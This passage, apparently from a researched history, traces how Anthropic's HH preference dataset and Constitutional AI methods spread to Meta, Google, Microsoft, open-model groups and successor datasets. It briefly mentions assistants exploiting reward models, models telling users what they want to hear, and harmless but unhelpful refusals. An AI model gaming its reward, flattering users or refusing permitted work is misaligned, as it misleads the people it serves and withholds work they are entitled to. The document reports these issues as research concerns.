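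The papers say almost nothing about this. The clearest acknowledgement is a single sentence from December 2021, about research findings rather than data, in which Askell and colleagues say that their comparisons of how methods scale "may also be useful for improving AI capabilities, without regard for safety". They respond that making AI systems safer requires understanding how those systems work. The surrounding passage is mostly about misuse, including systems for misinformation, censorship or oppression. They also feared that people might twist the words "helpful, honest, and harmless", or treat progress on alignment as an excuse for carelessness.

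The April 2022 paper presents help to rivals only as a benefit. Bai and colleagues objected to commercial moats because they wanted other companies' models to be safe too, so by their reasoning a competitor who trains on the data is a success. This reasoning works if the data mainly make the competitor's assistant safer. But the paper's results suggest that safety and usefulness are hard to separate, since Bai and colleagues expected aligned models to be "more user-friendly and deployable" than models without the training, and a competitor would pay for those qualities.

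The five drawbacks that Ganguli and colleagues listed in August don't mention competitors either. They present the saving of $600,000 or more as help for people who could not afford to collect the data, but a rich company could save the same money by downloading the files. The three companies they consulted were already deploying language models and stood to gain from the release, though that doesn't make their advice wrong. The dispute over whether publication sped up other developers came later.

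### Did anyone build the independent body?

Two later projects took up parts of the 2022 proposal. One is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), in which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues cite the idea of alignment data as a public good and say they agree with it. Researchers at the University of Oxford led the data collection, recruiting 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Each participant completed a survey on their background and values, then talked to several of 21 language models and rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so wages came to only about £16,000.

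Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to study what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew groups at random, let each one pick its favourite, and measured how well the choice suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to choose badly. Groups of 100 white participants picked models that the population as a whole liked on average, but non-white participants were worse off than when a representative group chose. No model satisfied a majority. Even the most popular one in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when shown with three others. An independent body would therefore need a rule for settling disagreements as well as data on what people prefer.

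Meta's Community Alignment dataset is much larger. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare it with PRISM and the HH dataset:

| | HH dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People who judged | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Judges per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
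| Written feedback | None | On whole conversations | On individual comparisons |

The figure of 115 people for the HH dataset is probably a mistake, since 115 is the number of red-team workers who answered a survey about their backgrounds, out of the 324 Ganguli and colleagues recruited. The broader contrast is still fair, because all 324 lived in the United States, about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks, and two-thirds of those who answered the survey had a degree, twice the national share.

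Choosing more representative judges solves only part of the problem, because judges can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, the preference for a religious one cannot appear in the data.

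Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and gave the same everyday requests to 21 models. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers clustered around secular values and individual self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, an average of only 15% of the sets contained at least one that reflected traditional values. The share rose to 60% when the researchers asked the model to write all four together and make them represent diverse values. They used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset. In the HH dataset, both replies in a pair came from Anthropic's models, so even a perfectly representative panel would have had a narrow choice.

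Neither project is the organization that the 2022 paper described. PRISM came from a temporary academic collaboration with grants from Meta, Microsoft and others, and Anthropic was among the companies that gave it research access or credits. Meta ran Community Alignment, and an outside advisory group reviewed the plans and gave feedback. Participants in both projects supplied preferences but had no say in what developers did with them. Kirk and colleagues admit that participation "remains thin", since the people whose judgements make RLHF work do not usually share in the profits.

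The new datasets have not replaced Anthropic's either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026), a study of why models tell users what they want to hear, analyses the HH dataset alongside Community Alignment and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers.

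## Open-model groups adopt the data in 2023, then replace it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, and within months many groups outside the large companies were trying to build an open equivalent. The HH dataset was one of the few sets of human comparisons they could download. On 1 February 2023, OpenAssistant, a volunteer project with this aim, uploaded a small reward model, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), to Hugging Face. The tags on its page list four training sets: the HH dataset, two sets of comparisons from OpenAI, and a set of synthetic answers.

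Later that month Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights researchers could request. Small groups now had a good pretrained model to start from, so they mainly lacked post-training data. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) wrote that large sets of human feedback were still scarce and that only a few laboratories had the resources to collect them.

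### The dataset becomes a worked example

A training library is code that handles the difficult engineering, so a user supplies little more than a model and some data. Its developers need a dataset for an example that shows the library works, and newcomers often run that example first.

In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) tested CarperAI's library by replicating OpenAI's work on summaries and Anthropic's work on a helpful assistant. For the assistant, they used the helpfulness pairs from the base and best-of-16 tranches. They cited Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming paper as the source of these pairs, but that paper describes the red-teaming transcripts, so a count based on citations would attribute this use to the wrong paper.

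They first fine-tuned models with 160 million to 20 billion parameters to imitate the chosen replies. Then they trained reward models on the pairs and ran PPO against the best one, which had six billion parameters and matched the preferences of Anthropic's workers on 72% of test pairs. Anthropic's own, much larger reward model had scored 70% to 74% on the same tranches. The public files were therefore enough to reproduce this part of the 2022 results quite closely.

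At every size, human judges preferred the PPO model at least 60% of the time over the model trained only to imitate chosen replies. Bai and colleagues had found that RLHF lowers small models' scores on standard tests, but people can still prefer the replies of a lower-scoring model. To reach 200,000 prompts for reinforcement learning in their replication, Havrilla and colleagues added conversations written by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model.

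They also tried implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which uses much less computing than PPO and learns from a fixed set of replies without generating new ones. They gave each chosen reply a reward of +1 and each rejected reply a reward of −1. These rewards worked better than the reward model's scores, probably because the reward model sometimes ranked the rejected reply above the chosen one. The ILQL models also beat the imitation models at least 60% of the time.

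With ILQL, a 20-billion-parameter model took 156 minutes on 32 GPUs to reach its highest reward on the HH data. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, it took 28 minutes on 16 GPUs. LoRA cut the compute from 83 GPU-hours to about 7.5 for almost the same reward, which a university group could afford if someone else had paid for the comparisons.

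*DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) describes a Microsoft library that replicates the InstructGPT training sequence. OpenAI had not released most of its comparisons, so anyone following that sequence needed other data. A model card titled *OPT-1.3b RLHFed by DeepSpeed-Chat* reproduces a training script that carries Microsoft's copyright notice. The script loads four datasets, including full-hh-rlhf, a copy of Anthropic's dataset. It uses 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning.

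The copy came from the user account Dahoas. Anyone who ran the script would have trained on Anthropic's comparisons without visiting Anthropic's repository, and perhaps without knowing the data's source, so such uses are very hard to count.

### Assistants that trained on the data

Several developers stated in 2023 that they had trained on the HH dataset. Among them were students at the University of California, Berkeley, who built Koala on top of LLaMA (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, *Koala*, 2023). Stability AI used the dataset in two assistants. It described the first in a model card, *stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b*, and announced the second, StableVicuna, as the first large open-source chatbot trained with RLHF.

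MosaicML, which Databricks bought later that year, released two more models in May, MPT-7B-Instruct and MPT-7B-Chat. *Introducing MPT-7B*, now on Databricks' website, covers both. MosaicML's model card, *MPT-7B-Chat* (2023), confirms the chat model's datasets. OpenAssistant also trained a larger reward model, documented in its *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model*.

| Model | How the developer used the HH dataset | Other data in the same stage |
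|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model | Reward model | Two OpenAI comparison sets, synthetic answers |
| OpenAssistant's Pythia reward model | Reward model, with a tenth of the data | OpenAssistant's own rankings, Stanford Human Preferences, three smaller sources |
| StableVicuna | Reward model | OpenAssistant's rankings, Stanford Human Preferences |
| Koala | Supervised fine-tuning, with markers for good and bad replies | ChatGPT conversations, Alpaca, OpenAI's comparisons and others |
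| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha | Supervised fine-tuning | Alpaca, GPT4All, Dolly, ShareGPT |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning on a filtered subset | Dolly |
| MPT-7B-Chat | Supervised fine-tuning | ShareGPT, HC3, Alpaca, Evol-Instruct |

Most of the other datasets in the table contain text from OpenAI's models. Alpaca is a Stanford dataset of 52,000 instructions and answers generated by text-davinci-003. ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. GPT4All contains more than 400,000 prompts and responses, which Stability AI attributes to GPT-4 in one document and to GPT-3.5 Turbo in the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in the title of the GPT4All report. HC3 pairs ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Dolly and Stanford Human Preferences came from people. Dolly contains about 15,000 instructions and answers written by Databricks employees, and Stanford Human Preferences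 records people's collective preferences between responses to questions and instructions.

Stability AI trained StableVicuna using both model-generated examples and human preferences. It started with Vicuna, a LLaMA model already fine-tuned as an assistant, and fine-tuned it further on OpenAssistant's conversations and almost 490,000 examples from OpenAI's models, which made up most of the new examples. It trained the reward model on human preferences, using 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset (about 31% of the total), 348,718 from Stanford Human Preferences and 7,213 from OpenAssistant.

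### Imitating replies that were meant for comparison

Four of the five assistants in the table used the pairs for supervised fine-tuning, which the dataset's Hugging Face page warns against. Some of their developers may have downloaded the data before the warning appeared.

Supervised fine-tuning on this data is dangerous mostly because of the harmlessness pairs, in which both replies may be bad. A reward model can still learn from the difference between them, but supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the chosen reply even if that reply is bad.

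Havrilla and colleagues also imitated chosen replies, but only from the helpfulness pairs. MosaicML filtered the data for MPT-7B-Instruct. In the model card for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha, Stability AI doesn't mention a filter or say whether it left out the rejected replies. The card includes a standard instruction telling the model that it is "a helpful and harmless open-source AI language model", so Stability AI adopted Anthropic's vocabulary along with its data.

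For Koala, Geng and colleagues at Berkeley kept both replies and put a marker before each one to show whether people had rated it good or bad, then always gave the model the positive marker when they used it. This method, which builds on earlier research, preserves some of the information in the comparison. It doesn't solve the problem with the harmlessness pairs, because a reply can get the positive marker only for being less harmful than the alternative. They still included adversarial prompts from the dataset to make Koala safer.

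Imitation also has a cost that the warning does not mention. Havrilla and colleagues tested their models on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage:

| Test and model | Original model | Imitating chosen replies | PPO without imitation first | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 6.9 billion parameters | 15.1% | 2.7% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| TriviaQA, 20 billion parameters | 25.9% | 4.1% | 22.7% | 25.1% |
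| LAMBADA, 6.9 billion parameters | 56.4% | 39.8% | 60.5% | 55.7% |
| LAMBADA, 20 billion parameters | 72.0% | 50.5% | 61.8% | 70.9% |

The same data lowered test scores far more when models imitated the replies than when they learned from the comparisons. Format may explain part of the drop, since a model trained to chat may answer in a sentence when the test expects a name. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the alignment tax comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning. This would help explain why OpenAI, which first fine-tuned on written answers, saw a tax, while Anthropic, which skipped that stage, saw small gains in its larger models.

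Skipping imitation worked for the larger models, but those with fewer than about six billion parameters could not learn from the reward model without it. A small group therefore needed comparisons and also good example answers, for which the HH dataset was a poor source.

In the HH dataset, people wrote the requests and chose between the replies, but Anthropic's models wrote the replies. A developer who fine-tunes on the chosen replies is thus distilling an Anthropic assistant from 2022, and people only picked which of its replies to copy. According to the card for MosaicML's *dolly_hhrlhf*, the combined dataset behind MPT-7B-Instruct, 44,496 of the 59,310 training samples (75%) came from Anthropic's data.

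### From StackExchange votes to StackLLaMA

Hugging Face's TRL library began in 2019 as a rewrite of OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment with human preferences. *StackLlama*, the library's guide to training an assistant, uses questions and answers from StackExchange because gathering human feedback is complex and expensive. It follows a recipe Anthropic had published but uses none of Anthropic's data.

In 2021, Askell and colleagues scored StackExchange answers as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus one if the asker accepted the answer. Hugging Face later followed the same approach to prepare a public copy of the data for training reward models. The StackLLaMA developers used the scores to decide which of two answers people had preferred.

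Suppose a question has three answers. The first has 30 upvotes and the asker accepted it, so it scores 5 + 1 = 6. The others have six and five upvotes, and both score 3. The first answer outscores each of the others, which gives two preference pairs, and the tie between the other two gives none. The rounding removes small differences in votes, which may have little to do with quality.

Training followed the usual sequence. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, it helps if the model is already good at the subject before reinforcement learning begins. The developers therefore first trained LLaMA to predict StackExchange text, using a subset of a collection of more than ten million examples. They then trained a reward model on the ranked answers and used it for reinforcement learning. Hugging Face released the resulting model and the whole training pipeline.

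StackLLaMA relied much more on StackExchange votes than Anthropic did. Askell and colleagues used the votes only to prepare a reward model for later training on human comparisons. StackLLaMA had no later comparisons, so votes alone determined which answers it treated as good. Votes are a reasonable guide for programming questions, but they provide very little information about when to refuse a dangerous request. The harmlessness half of the HH dataset covered such requests and had no real public substitute in early 2023.

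### Did Anthropic's data or OpenAI's text make these assistants better?

Of these assistants, only Koala has a direct comparison between versions trained with and without open datasets. Geng and colleagues trained Koala-Distill on what they called ChatGPT distillation data, and Koala-All on the same data plus several open datasets, the largest of which was the HH dataset, with about 160,000 pairs. About 100 crowdworkers judged the answers to two sets of 180 questions.

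Koala-All did slightly worse on both test sets, though the difference might not be significant. The researchers had expected the extra data to help. They concluded that the ChatGPT conversations were so good that adding twice as much open data brought no significant improvement. They suggested that developers might be able to build effective assistants entirely from the outputs of larger models.

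The experiment compared two mixtures of data, so it did not isolate the effect of the HH dataset. The open data also included Alpaca, which OpenAI's model had written, and comparisons of summaries that have little to do with chatting. The distillation data included about 60,000 human answers from HC3, more than the roughly 57,000 examples from ChatGPT. Geng and colleagues said that Anthropic's data gave Koala "both capabilities and additional safety protections", but the crowdworkers judged quality and correctness, so they could easily have missed any gain in safety.

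Still, the result is plausible. ChatGPT was a much better assistant in 2023 than the models that wrote Anthropic's replies in 2021 and 2022, and a model that imitates text gains little from the human judgement behind it. Training Koala took six hours on one server with eight GPUs and typically cost less than $100. Crowdworkers rated Koala-All at least as good as Stanford's Alpaca in 70% of cases on the group's own questions, which users had posted online.

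MosaicML, by contrast, judged its mixture of Dolly and HH data slightly better in quality than the Alpaca dataset, although it gave no figures on the card. Köpf and colleagues also criticized datasets generated by language models as limited in complexity, creativity and quality, though they had a reason to stress this because they were promoting their own dataset.

MosaicML used Anthropic's data mainly because of its licence. The company liked that Dolly allowed commercial use but wanted more examples, and adding part of the HH dataset made the combined dataset four times as large while still allowing commercial use. Businesses could therefore use MPT-7B-Instruct, but not MPT-7B-Chat, which was also trained on Alpaca and ShareGPT data. Stability AI said it had put StableLM-Tuned-Alpha under a non-commercial licence to match Alpaca's, and the Berkeley group restricted its Koala demonstration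 to academic research, partly because of OpenAI's terms.

For these developers, text from OpenAI's models was probably better for teaching a model how to answer. But unlike ChatGPT conversations, the HH dataset could be used freely by companies and contained judgements for training a reward model.

### Volunteers write their own replies

OpenAssistant used Anthropic's data for its reward models while building a replacement. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to the replacement, a public dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. People wrote almost all the messages, including the assistant's replies. Volunteers also ranked replies to the same message, which produced preference data.

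The project avoided both Anthropic's narrow choice of replies and OpenAI's licence terms. However, its annotators were unrepresentative, since 89% identified as male and their median age was 26. RLHF also had mixed results. It raised a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's rating on a chatbot comparison from 979 to 1,068 but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15.

Köpf and colleagues suspected that how they had collected their rankings was partly to blame. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on replies by the model OpenAI was training, whereas theirs was trained on replies written by people. A reward model trained only on comparisons of human writing may be bad at detecting a language model's typical mistakes.

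### GPT-4 takes over the labelling

UltraFeedback, which appeared in autumn 2023, used GPT-4 instead of human judges to score several responses to each prompt. Lambert explains that developers turn such scores into preference pairs by matching the highest-scoring response with a randomly selected lower-scoring one. If four responses score 9, 7, 6 and 4, the first is the chosen response, and any of the other three can be the rejected one.

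This arrangement suited DPO. It also let developers compare responses from many models, whereas the HH dataset has only Anthropic's. UltraFeedback gradually replaced HH in worked examples too. *RLHF 101*, a tutorial written by outside researchers and hosted by Hugging Face, uses UltraFeedback with a Llama 3 model and a ready-made reward model.

The licence was again the problem, because OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, and the GPT-4 labels are outputs. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that UltraFeedback and a similar dataset called Nectar were popular in academia but carried legal risks for businesses, which often could not use them.

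Wang and colleagues also listed the datasets that businesses could use: the HH dataset, OpenAssistant's dataset and NVIDIA's first HelpSteer. They judged all three weaker than datasets labelled by GPT-4, and said that models trained on them were less well aligned. By 2024, the HH dataset still had the advantage of its licence, but no longer that of its quality.

### NVIDIA pays for human judgements again

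NVIDIA instead built HelpSteer2, a carefully checked, human-annotated dataset of only about 10,000 pairs, roughly a sixteenth as many as Anthropic released. Its responses came from six models, while the first HelpSteer used one. Five of the six were NVIDIA's own, and the other was Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

People rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and up to five if the first three disagreed a lot. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed most. For example, if five people rated a response 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 for helpfulness, the average of all five would be 0.8, but the average of the closest three is 0. If the closest three were more than two points apart, the researchers dropped the task.

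Annotators' agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 on weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, after NVIDIA worked with its data vendor to make sure they understood the guidelines in the same way. Removing the tasks with the most disagreement raised it to 0.791, though part of that increase follows automatically from the removal. Anthropic, by contrast, had mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" meant.

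The main test was RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives a higher score to the better of two answers. A reward model that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2 came first in June 2024 with a score of 92.0, but it had 340 billion parameters, so the data alone don't explain the result. Wang and colleagues made a more relevant comparison by training the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on different commercially usable datasets. HelpSteer2 produced a much better reward model than the others. NVIDIA ran this comparison on its own dataset, so it is stronger evidence that all of the top ten models on RewardBench had used HelpSteer2 by November.

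NVIDIA then asked annotators to compare the two responses directly and explain their choices in writing. The HH dataset does not include such explanations. In October 2024, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model trained on the expanded data scored 94.1, the highest among more than 140 reward models. HelpSteer3-Preference followed in 2025 and covers a wider range of tasks and languages.

### Why a better dataset was not enough

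These datasets share a weakness with Anthropic's because most developers who use them are training a different model from the ones that generated the responses. Ideally, a developer would collect new comparisons for every new model. This is slow and expensive with human judges, but a model can label another batch of responses overnight.

The Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3, a post-training recipe, with its data and code in November 2024. The developers, led by Lambert, generated responses with the model they were training as well as with other models, and had GPT-4o rate them. They kept UltraFeedback's basic method but could repeat it for each new model. The procedure for making comparisons was now the main thing worth sharing, because any particular set of comparisons would soon be out of date. The institute later published its Olmo 3 models in stages, so other people can take a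 model that has finished supervised fine-tuning and try their own preference training on it.

Some developers still choose the HH dataset. For *Olmo-HH-Helpful*, the Hugging Face user xiaoqingsun004 used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the base tranche of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, and made four variants for a project. Another model card, *reward model hh rlhf*, describes a half-billion-parameter reward model trained on 25,000 of the pairs and labels its results experimental. Both are research exercises, more like the 2023 trlX replication than the assistants that Stability AI and MosaicML hoped people would use.

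Those assistants are now mostly of historical interest. Hugging Face recently counted 706 downloads in a month for the larger version of StableLM-Tuned-Alpha. The HelpSteer2 dataset had more than 300,000 downloads in its first four months, though automated scripts often download the same files many times, so download counts overstate how many people train on a dataset.

Human comparisons have not become much easier to get. Lambert states that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. This may be slightly too strong, because OpenAssistant released its rankings, its guidelines for volunteers and its models in 2023, although it mixed other people's comparisons into at least some of its reward models. The claim is more convincing for current models. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent source of human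 preference data released for models, and says that many new teams avoid collecting their own data by using AI feedback or someone else's reward model.

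## How large AI companies used the data and the methods

Small groups trained on Anthropic's comparisons because they could not afford to collect their own. Meta also used them, despite having the money to collect its own. In July 2023, it released Llama 2, a family of open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Llama 2-Chat, versions trained as assistants. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the assistants' preference data in more detail than almost any large company has provided since.

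### Anthropic's share of the Llama 2 data

Touvron and colleagues list eight sources of comparisons for their reward models. The shares below follow from their counts:

| Source | Comparisons | Share | Average turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own | 1,418,091 | 48.6% | 3.9 |
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 | 35.6% | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 6.0% | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, helpful | 122,387 | 4.2% | 3.0 |
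| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 2.6% | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, harmless | 43,966 | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.1% | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | 13,333 | 0.5% | 1.0 |

(The rows add up to 2,920,903, which is 1,577 more than the total printed in the paper. The difference is too small to affect the shares.)

Anthropic's 166,353 comparisons made up 5.7% of all the comparisons and 11% of the public ones. They made up only about 2% of the text, because Meta's examples were several times longer. But they were the only public comparisons on the list that came from conversations with more than one turn, which a chat assistant has to handle.

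Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because Bai and colleagues had found that the two goals conflict. It trained the helpfulness model on all its own helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of data sampled from its safety data and the public sets. Meta's paper doesn't give the number of Anthropic pairs in that sample.

The safety model trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which together made up 90% of its data. The other 10% was helpfulness comparisons from Meta and the public datasets. This helpfulness data improved accuracy most on pairs where both answers were safe.

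Anthropic's harmless pairs therefore mattered more than their 1.5% share suggests. Meta doesn't say how many of its 1.4 million comparisons were about safety, but in a separate experiment its full training set had about 100,000 safety samples and 900,000 helpfulness samples. If its comparisons were split the same way, roughly 140,000 were about safety, and Anthropic's pairs would have been almost a quarter of all the safety comparisons. This estimate is rough, but Anthropic's was the one public set that Meta singled out for use in full.

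### A head start of a few weeks

Meta trained early versions of its reward models on public comparison data while its own annotators were still producing theirs. The annotators' comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, starting with 5,561 in the first. The total reached 138,360 after five weeks and passed the number Anthropic had released in the sixth. The last batch had 249,356 comparisons, one and a half times as many as Meta had taken from Anthropic.

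Meta continued to train its reward models on public comparisons after collecting a large amount of its own data. The public comparisons were of answers from other models or from people, while Meta's reward models only needed to judge answers from Llama 2-Chat. Training on data from a different source can make a model worse at its main task, which researchers call negative transfer. Touvron and colleagues kept the public data because they saw no negative transfer and thought the data might help the reward models generalize and make them harder for the assistant to exploit.

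This means only that the public data did no visible harm. Touvron and colleagues did not report testing the final reward models with and without Anthropic's pairs, so the benefit is unknown.

Their other tests suggest that the public data would not have been enough. They tried OpenAssistant's small DeBERTa reward model, which had trained on the HH dataset, and compared it with GPT-4 and their own models:

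| Judge | Anthropic helpful | Anthropic harmless | Meta helpful | Meta safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's reward model | 67.7% | 68.4% | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4 | Not tested | Not tested | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 72.0% | 71.0% | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Meta's safety model | 55.4% | 74.7% | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so OpenAssistant's model was barely useful for judging the answers Meta cared about. Part of the gap comes from the model's small size. Meta's pairs were also harder, since even Meta's own reward models scored lower on them than on Anthropic's pairs.

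For Llama 2's supervised fine-tuning, Meta set aside millions of example answers from outside datasets and got notably better results from a much smaller set of its own, which eventually reached 27,540. Llama 2 is therefore a better illustration of reusing preference comparisons than of imitating the replies in them.

An assistant can learn to get higher scores from its reward model without getting better. To check for this, Touvron and colleagues also used public comparison datasets to train a more general reward model. They saw no sign that their main reward models' scores were diverging from human preferences.

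### What the same data would have cost

In *Llama 2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimated that Meta's preference data would have cost about $25 million at market rates. He was guessing from outside the company, and the post also gives conflicting figures of $20 million and $8 million. In a correction dated 19 July, he explained that he had been off by a factor of two because he counted prompts instead of comparisons.

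Meta's comparisons would have cost about $5.60 each if the total was $8 million, or about $17.60 each if it was $25 million. At those rates, Anthropic's 166,353 comparisons would have cost between $0.9 million and $2.9 million. The true figure is probably towards the lower end of that range or below it, because Anthropic's conversations were much shorter and so quicker to judge.

That would have been an enormous sum for the Berkeley students who built Koala, but for Meta it was a small part of the budget. Meta probably benefited mainly from having a working reward model a few weeks sooner.

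### What Meta took from the written recipe

Meta also used Anthropic's methods, including context distillation. To make its model safer, Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile request, then trained the model to give the resulting answer without the instruction. This helped with requests that the model had handled badly, but when the original answer was already good, the new one was often vague and full of generic concerns. Meta therefore kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

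Context distillation also inspired a second technique, Ghost Attention, which trains the assistant to keep following an instruction given at the start of a conversation, such as to speak as Napoleon. In a human evaluation, responses from the version without Ghost Attention no longer reflected such details by the sixth turn, while responses from the version with it still did at the twentieth.

Elsewhere Meta did what Anthropic had not. Its annotators picked the safer of two answers to a hostile request, as Bai and colleagues had advised after doing the opposite. It also used the strength of each preference, which Anthropic had collected but mostly ignored. The reward model's loss became

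loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

where the margin m is larger when the annotator had a stronger preference. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. Without a margin the loss is 0.37. If the annotator called the chosen answer "significantly better" and m is 1, the loss is 0.80, so training pushes harder to separate the two scores. The change raised average accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test only from 62.5% to about 63%.

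### Google's experiments

Google's researchers also trained on the HH dataset in published experiments, but they did not identify any product trained on it. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI feedback could replace human feedback. Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI had not compared the two directly. The HH dataset made the comparison easy because people had already labelled its pairs and a model could relabel them.

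Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to compare pairs of replies. They prompted it to explain which reply was better, then measured how likely it was to answer "1" or "2". A reply's position tends to affect a model's choice, so they repeated the prompt with the order reversed and averaged the results. A reply with a 70% chance of being better in one order and 50% in the other would get a label of 60%.

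They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a small PaLM 2 assistant. People judged the results:

| | No preference training | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: preferred over the untrained version | | 64% | 63% |
| Harmlessness: answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining both kinds did not improve on human labels alone. Anthropic's crowdworkers supplied the human labels, but other people rated the final answers. Differences between these two groups may explain part of the large gap in harmlessness, so the gap doesn't prove that a model judges harm better than people do.

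They also tried skipping the reward model and having the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The result is an average weighted by the judge's confidence in each score, so a 60% chance of 8 and a 40% chance of 6 gives 7.2. On helpfulness, people preferred this assistant to the untrained version 66% of the time. In this test the judge and the assistant's starting point were the same small model, so the model improved using its own judgements.

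*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LoRA could match full training throughout RLHF. It used only the harmlessness half of Anthropic's HH dataset. On those pairs, the LoRA reward model was slightly more accurate than the fully trained one (78.7% against 76.6%), trained 1.6 times as fast and needed 43% of the memory. A larger PaLM 2 model judged 98.2% of the LoRA assistant's answers harmless, compared with 96.6% after full training and 75.5% before reinforcement learning.

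In both papers, Google's researchers used Anthropic's data as a standard test to compare training methods. Neither paper is evidence that Google trained Gemini, its main family of assistants, on the data.

### Microsoft's released models

Microsoft used the HH preference dataset in safety training for Phi-3, a family of open-weight models released in April 2024. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) also cites BeaverTails, a public dataset about harmful answers, as a source of preference data for this training.

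Microsoft gives more detail in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). It used the safety data for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, after changing the public datasets in several ways, including having GPT-4 write new responses. These responses replaced the replies by Anthropic's models, while the requests that people had written stayed the same. This avoids imitating a reply that was merely the less harmful of two bad ones. Microsoft doesn't say how many responses it replaced, so it is unclear how many of the original human choices still affected training.

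Microsoft then had a separate team attack the models, made new training data for the weaknesses the team found, and repeated the process several times. The models' harmful answers to that team's prompts fell by 75% on average. This drop came from the whole process, including Microsoft's private data, so it doesn't measure the effect of the HH dataset.

Phi-3 also used Anthropic's data less visibly, through BeaverTails, a dataset of more than 300,000 annotated question-answer pairs. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the HH dataset, reports that BeaverTails' developers created it from Anthropic's data, and cites the red-teaming paper as the source. A company that trains on BeaverTails is therefore building partly on Anthropic's work, even if it never mentions Anthropic. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, then ranked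 answers to the same question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The labels on single answers can also be used to train a safety classifier, a model that flags harmful text.

Microsoft cited the same two datasets again in its *Phi-4 Technical Report* (December 2024). The sentence is almost identical to the one about Phi-3, but in it Microsoft itself says that it used the data in a released model, more than two years after Anthropic published the data.

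### Written principles at Google and DeepSeek

Other companies, including Google, adopted Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and revises answers by written principles. *Gemini* (2023) describes part of the safety training for Google's first Gemini models as "loosely inspired from Constitutional AI". Google's researchers listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and unfounded medical advice, and collected requests likely to provoke each one. A language model then revised its answers and chose between several candidates, using versions of Google's content policy as the "constitutions". The principles varied with the request, and those for questions about elections, for example, encouraged the model not to take sides.

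This produced examples for supervised fine-tuning, alongside others written by people. The report ties this training to two products, Gemini Advanced and the Gemini API Ultra model, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a citation. The word "loosely" is still important because Google used its own policies and did not report using Anthropic's principles. Its researchers also encountered the problem of harmless but unhelpful refusals, which Bai and colleagues had described.

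DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, wrote in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it used "the constitutional AI approach" for open-ended questions, with the model's own votes as feedback. Programs can check many answers in mathematics and coding, but they cannot check answers to open-ended questions.

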